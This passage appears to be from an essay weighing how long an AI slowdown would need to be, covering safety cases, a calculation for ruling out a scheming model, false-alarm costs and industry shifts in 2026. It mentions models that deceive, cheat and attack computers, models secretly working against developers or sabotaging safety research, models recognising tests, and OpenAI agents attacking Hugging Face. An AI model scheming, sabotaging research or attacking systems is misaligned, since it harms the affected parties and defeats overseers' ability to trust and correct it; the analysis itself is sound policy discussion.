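Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though he offers no calculation. He argues that researchers would learn a great deal from more time with today's models because these models can deceive, cheat and attack computers. He compares alignment research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. He doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The US lead over China is far too short for such a slowdown, so he concludes that it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate that agreement.

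The disagreement comes partly from different standards. A year or two of research might cut a 20 per cent risk to 10 per cent, which would be a great reduction, but nobody would accept a 10 per cent risk from a power station. Amodei made a stronger claim in November, writing that the right choices could make the risks "very small". That is much harder to defend if timelines are short.

Developers could use a safety case, a structured argument that outsiders can audit, to try to prove that a system meets a strict standard. One AI safety researcher sets the standard at no more than a 0.25 per cent chance of existential catastrophe over a company's lifetime. If AI that outperforms the best human experts arrives by the end of 2028, the researcher gives developers less than a 20 per cent chance of meeting it. Meeting the standard would require the highest level of security against states and ruling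 out that the model was secretly working against its developers.

Even if most of the evidence looked good, this researcher might still see a 3 per cent chance that a model was scheming. To reduce that to 0.25 per cent, a developer would need further evidence that is about 12 times as likely to appear if the model is honest:

(0.03 ÷ 0.97) ÷ (0.0025 ÷ 0.9975) ≈ 12.

Few tests are that informative when a model may know that it is in a test.

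AI could also speed up this work. Suppose it makes safety research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast the next. That adds 2 + 9 = 11 years of work, though perhaps half would be lost to delays and other difficulties. The remaining five and a half years would be a large gain, but most of it would come from the second year's systems, and their developer would first have to show that those systems weren't sabotaging the research.

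A company that refused to continue without a safety case might have to stop for many years and would probably no longer be a frontier developer. The researcher therefore expects companies to continue without one, and recommends tests that could change what they do. On a short timeline, a test that might produce clear evidence of danger is worth funding, and is worth much more than one that could only add minor support to a safety case and that nobody would act on if the result were bad.

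These estimates are all informed judgements, since nobody has aligned a superintelligence. But even without knowing how long alignment will take, a developer can see that a 60-day wait is useful on Amodei's view and far too short on Lifland's.

### The cost of acting too early

Urgency can also lead people to act on weak evidence. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that looks primitive today, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The caution did little harm at the time, but Tech Trenches still dates the industry's alarms to 2019 and treats Amodei's latest essay as another in the same series.

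A false alarm can cost a company more in credibility than in revenue. As an invented example, suppose that a pause costs $3 billion and would certainly prevent $300 billion of damage if a warning is real. Counting only those costs, the pause is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is real is above 1 per cent. Now suppose that a false alarm makes people 20 percentage points less likely to act on the next warning, which has a 10 per cent chance of being real and is equally serious. That adds an expected cost of

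0.2 × 0.1 × $300 billion = $6 billion.

The pause is then worthwhile only if the chance is above about 3 per cent. That threshold is still low, so the example mostly supports acting early, at least when the pause is short. A company that counts only its own losses would demand much stronger evidence, because most of the $300 billion would fall on other people.

Bad rules can do lasting damage too. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) warns that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow a voluntary standard, could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. But Karnofsky thinks a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades to develop, so waiting for one might mean tolerating a lot of danger.

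Karnofsky proposes treating early safeguards like early versions of a product. A company should publish a rough commitment, try it and revise it as problems appear. He would judge companies more on how often they revise the commitment and whether they resolve the questions they left open than on how thoroughly they justify the first version. This suits short timelines because companies can start using a safeguard before they have perfected it. But it also gives them an easy way to weaken their promises. When Anthropic revised its safety framework in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause, and anyone judging companies by the number of revisions would have counted that as progress.

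### Does urgency loosen the limits?

Leaders changed their positions quickly in 2026. In June, Anthropic said it would slow down if every rival did the same. By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down and had promised to admit embedded evaluators regardless of what other companies did. In November, Anthropic said it was unilaterally delaying a training run. Amodei says two things convinced him over a few months: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He may also have had commercial reasons, but both events were real, and no law or contract changed in that time to make slowing down easier.

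OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI's parent company supported Amodei's September call, according to The Indian Express, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and Nvidia both signed the White House accord. Urgency made oversight acceptable to them, but signing didn't require them to accept the case for slowing down, because the accord covers audits and internal controls and sets no limit on pace.

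Fear about shorter timelines has loosened some limits more than others. A frightened board may accept a loss of revenue that it would have refused earlier, and a frightened government can grant an antitrust exemption. Fear also helps with staffing, since engineers volunteer for safety work and managers let them transfer. But new recruits still need months to learn the job, and a supplier that has promised chips in 2028 still can't deliver them in 2027.

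Urgency can also make rivals less willing to cooperate, since players in the repeated game held back only when the race seemed likely to continue. Governments may reason the same way. Lifland wants the United States to pause first and negotiate with China, but if China were determined to race, he would have American developers resume and go as slowly as they could without losing.
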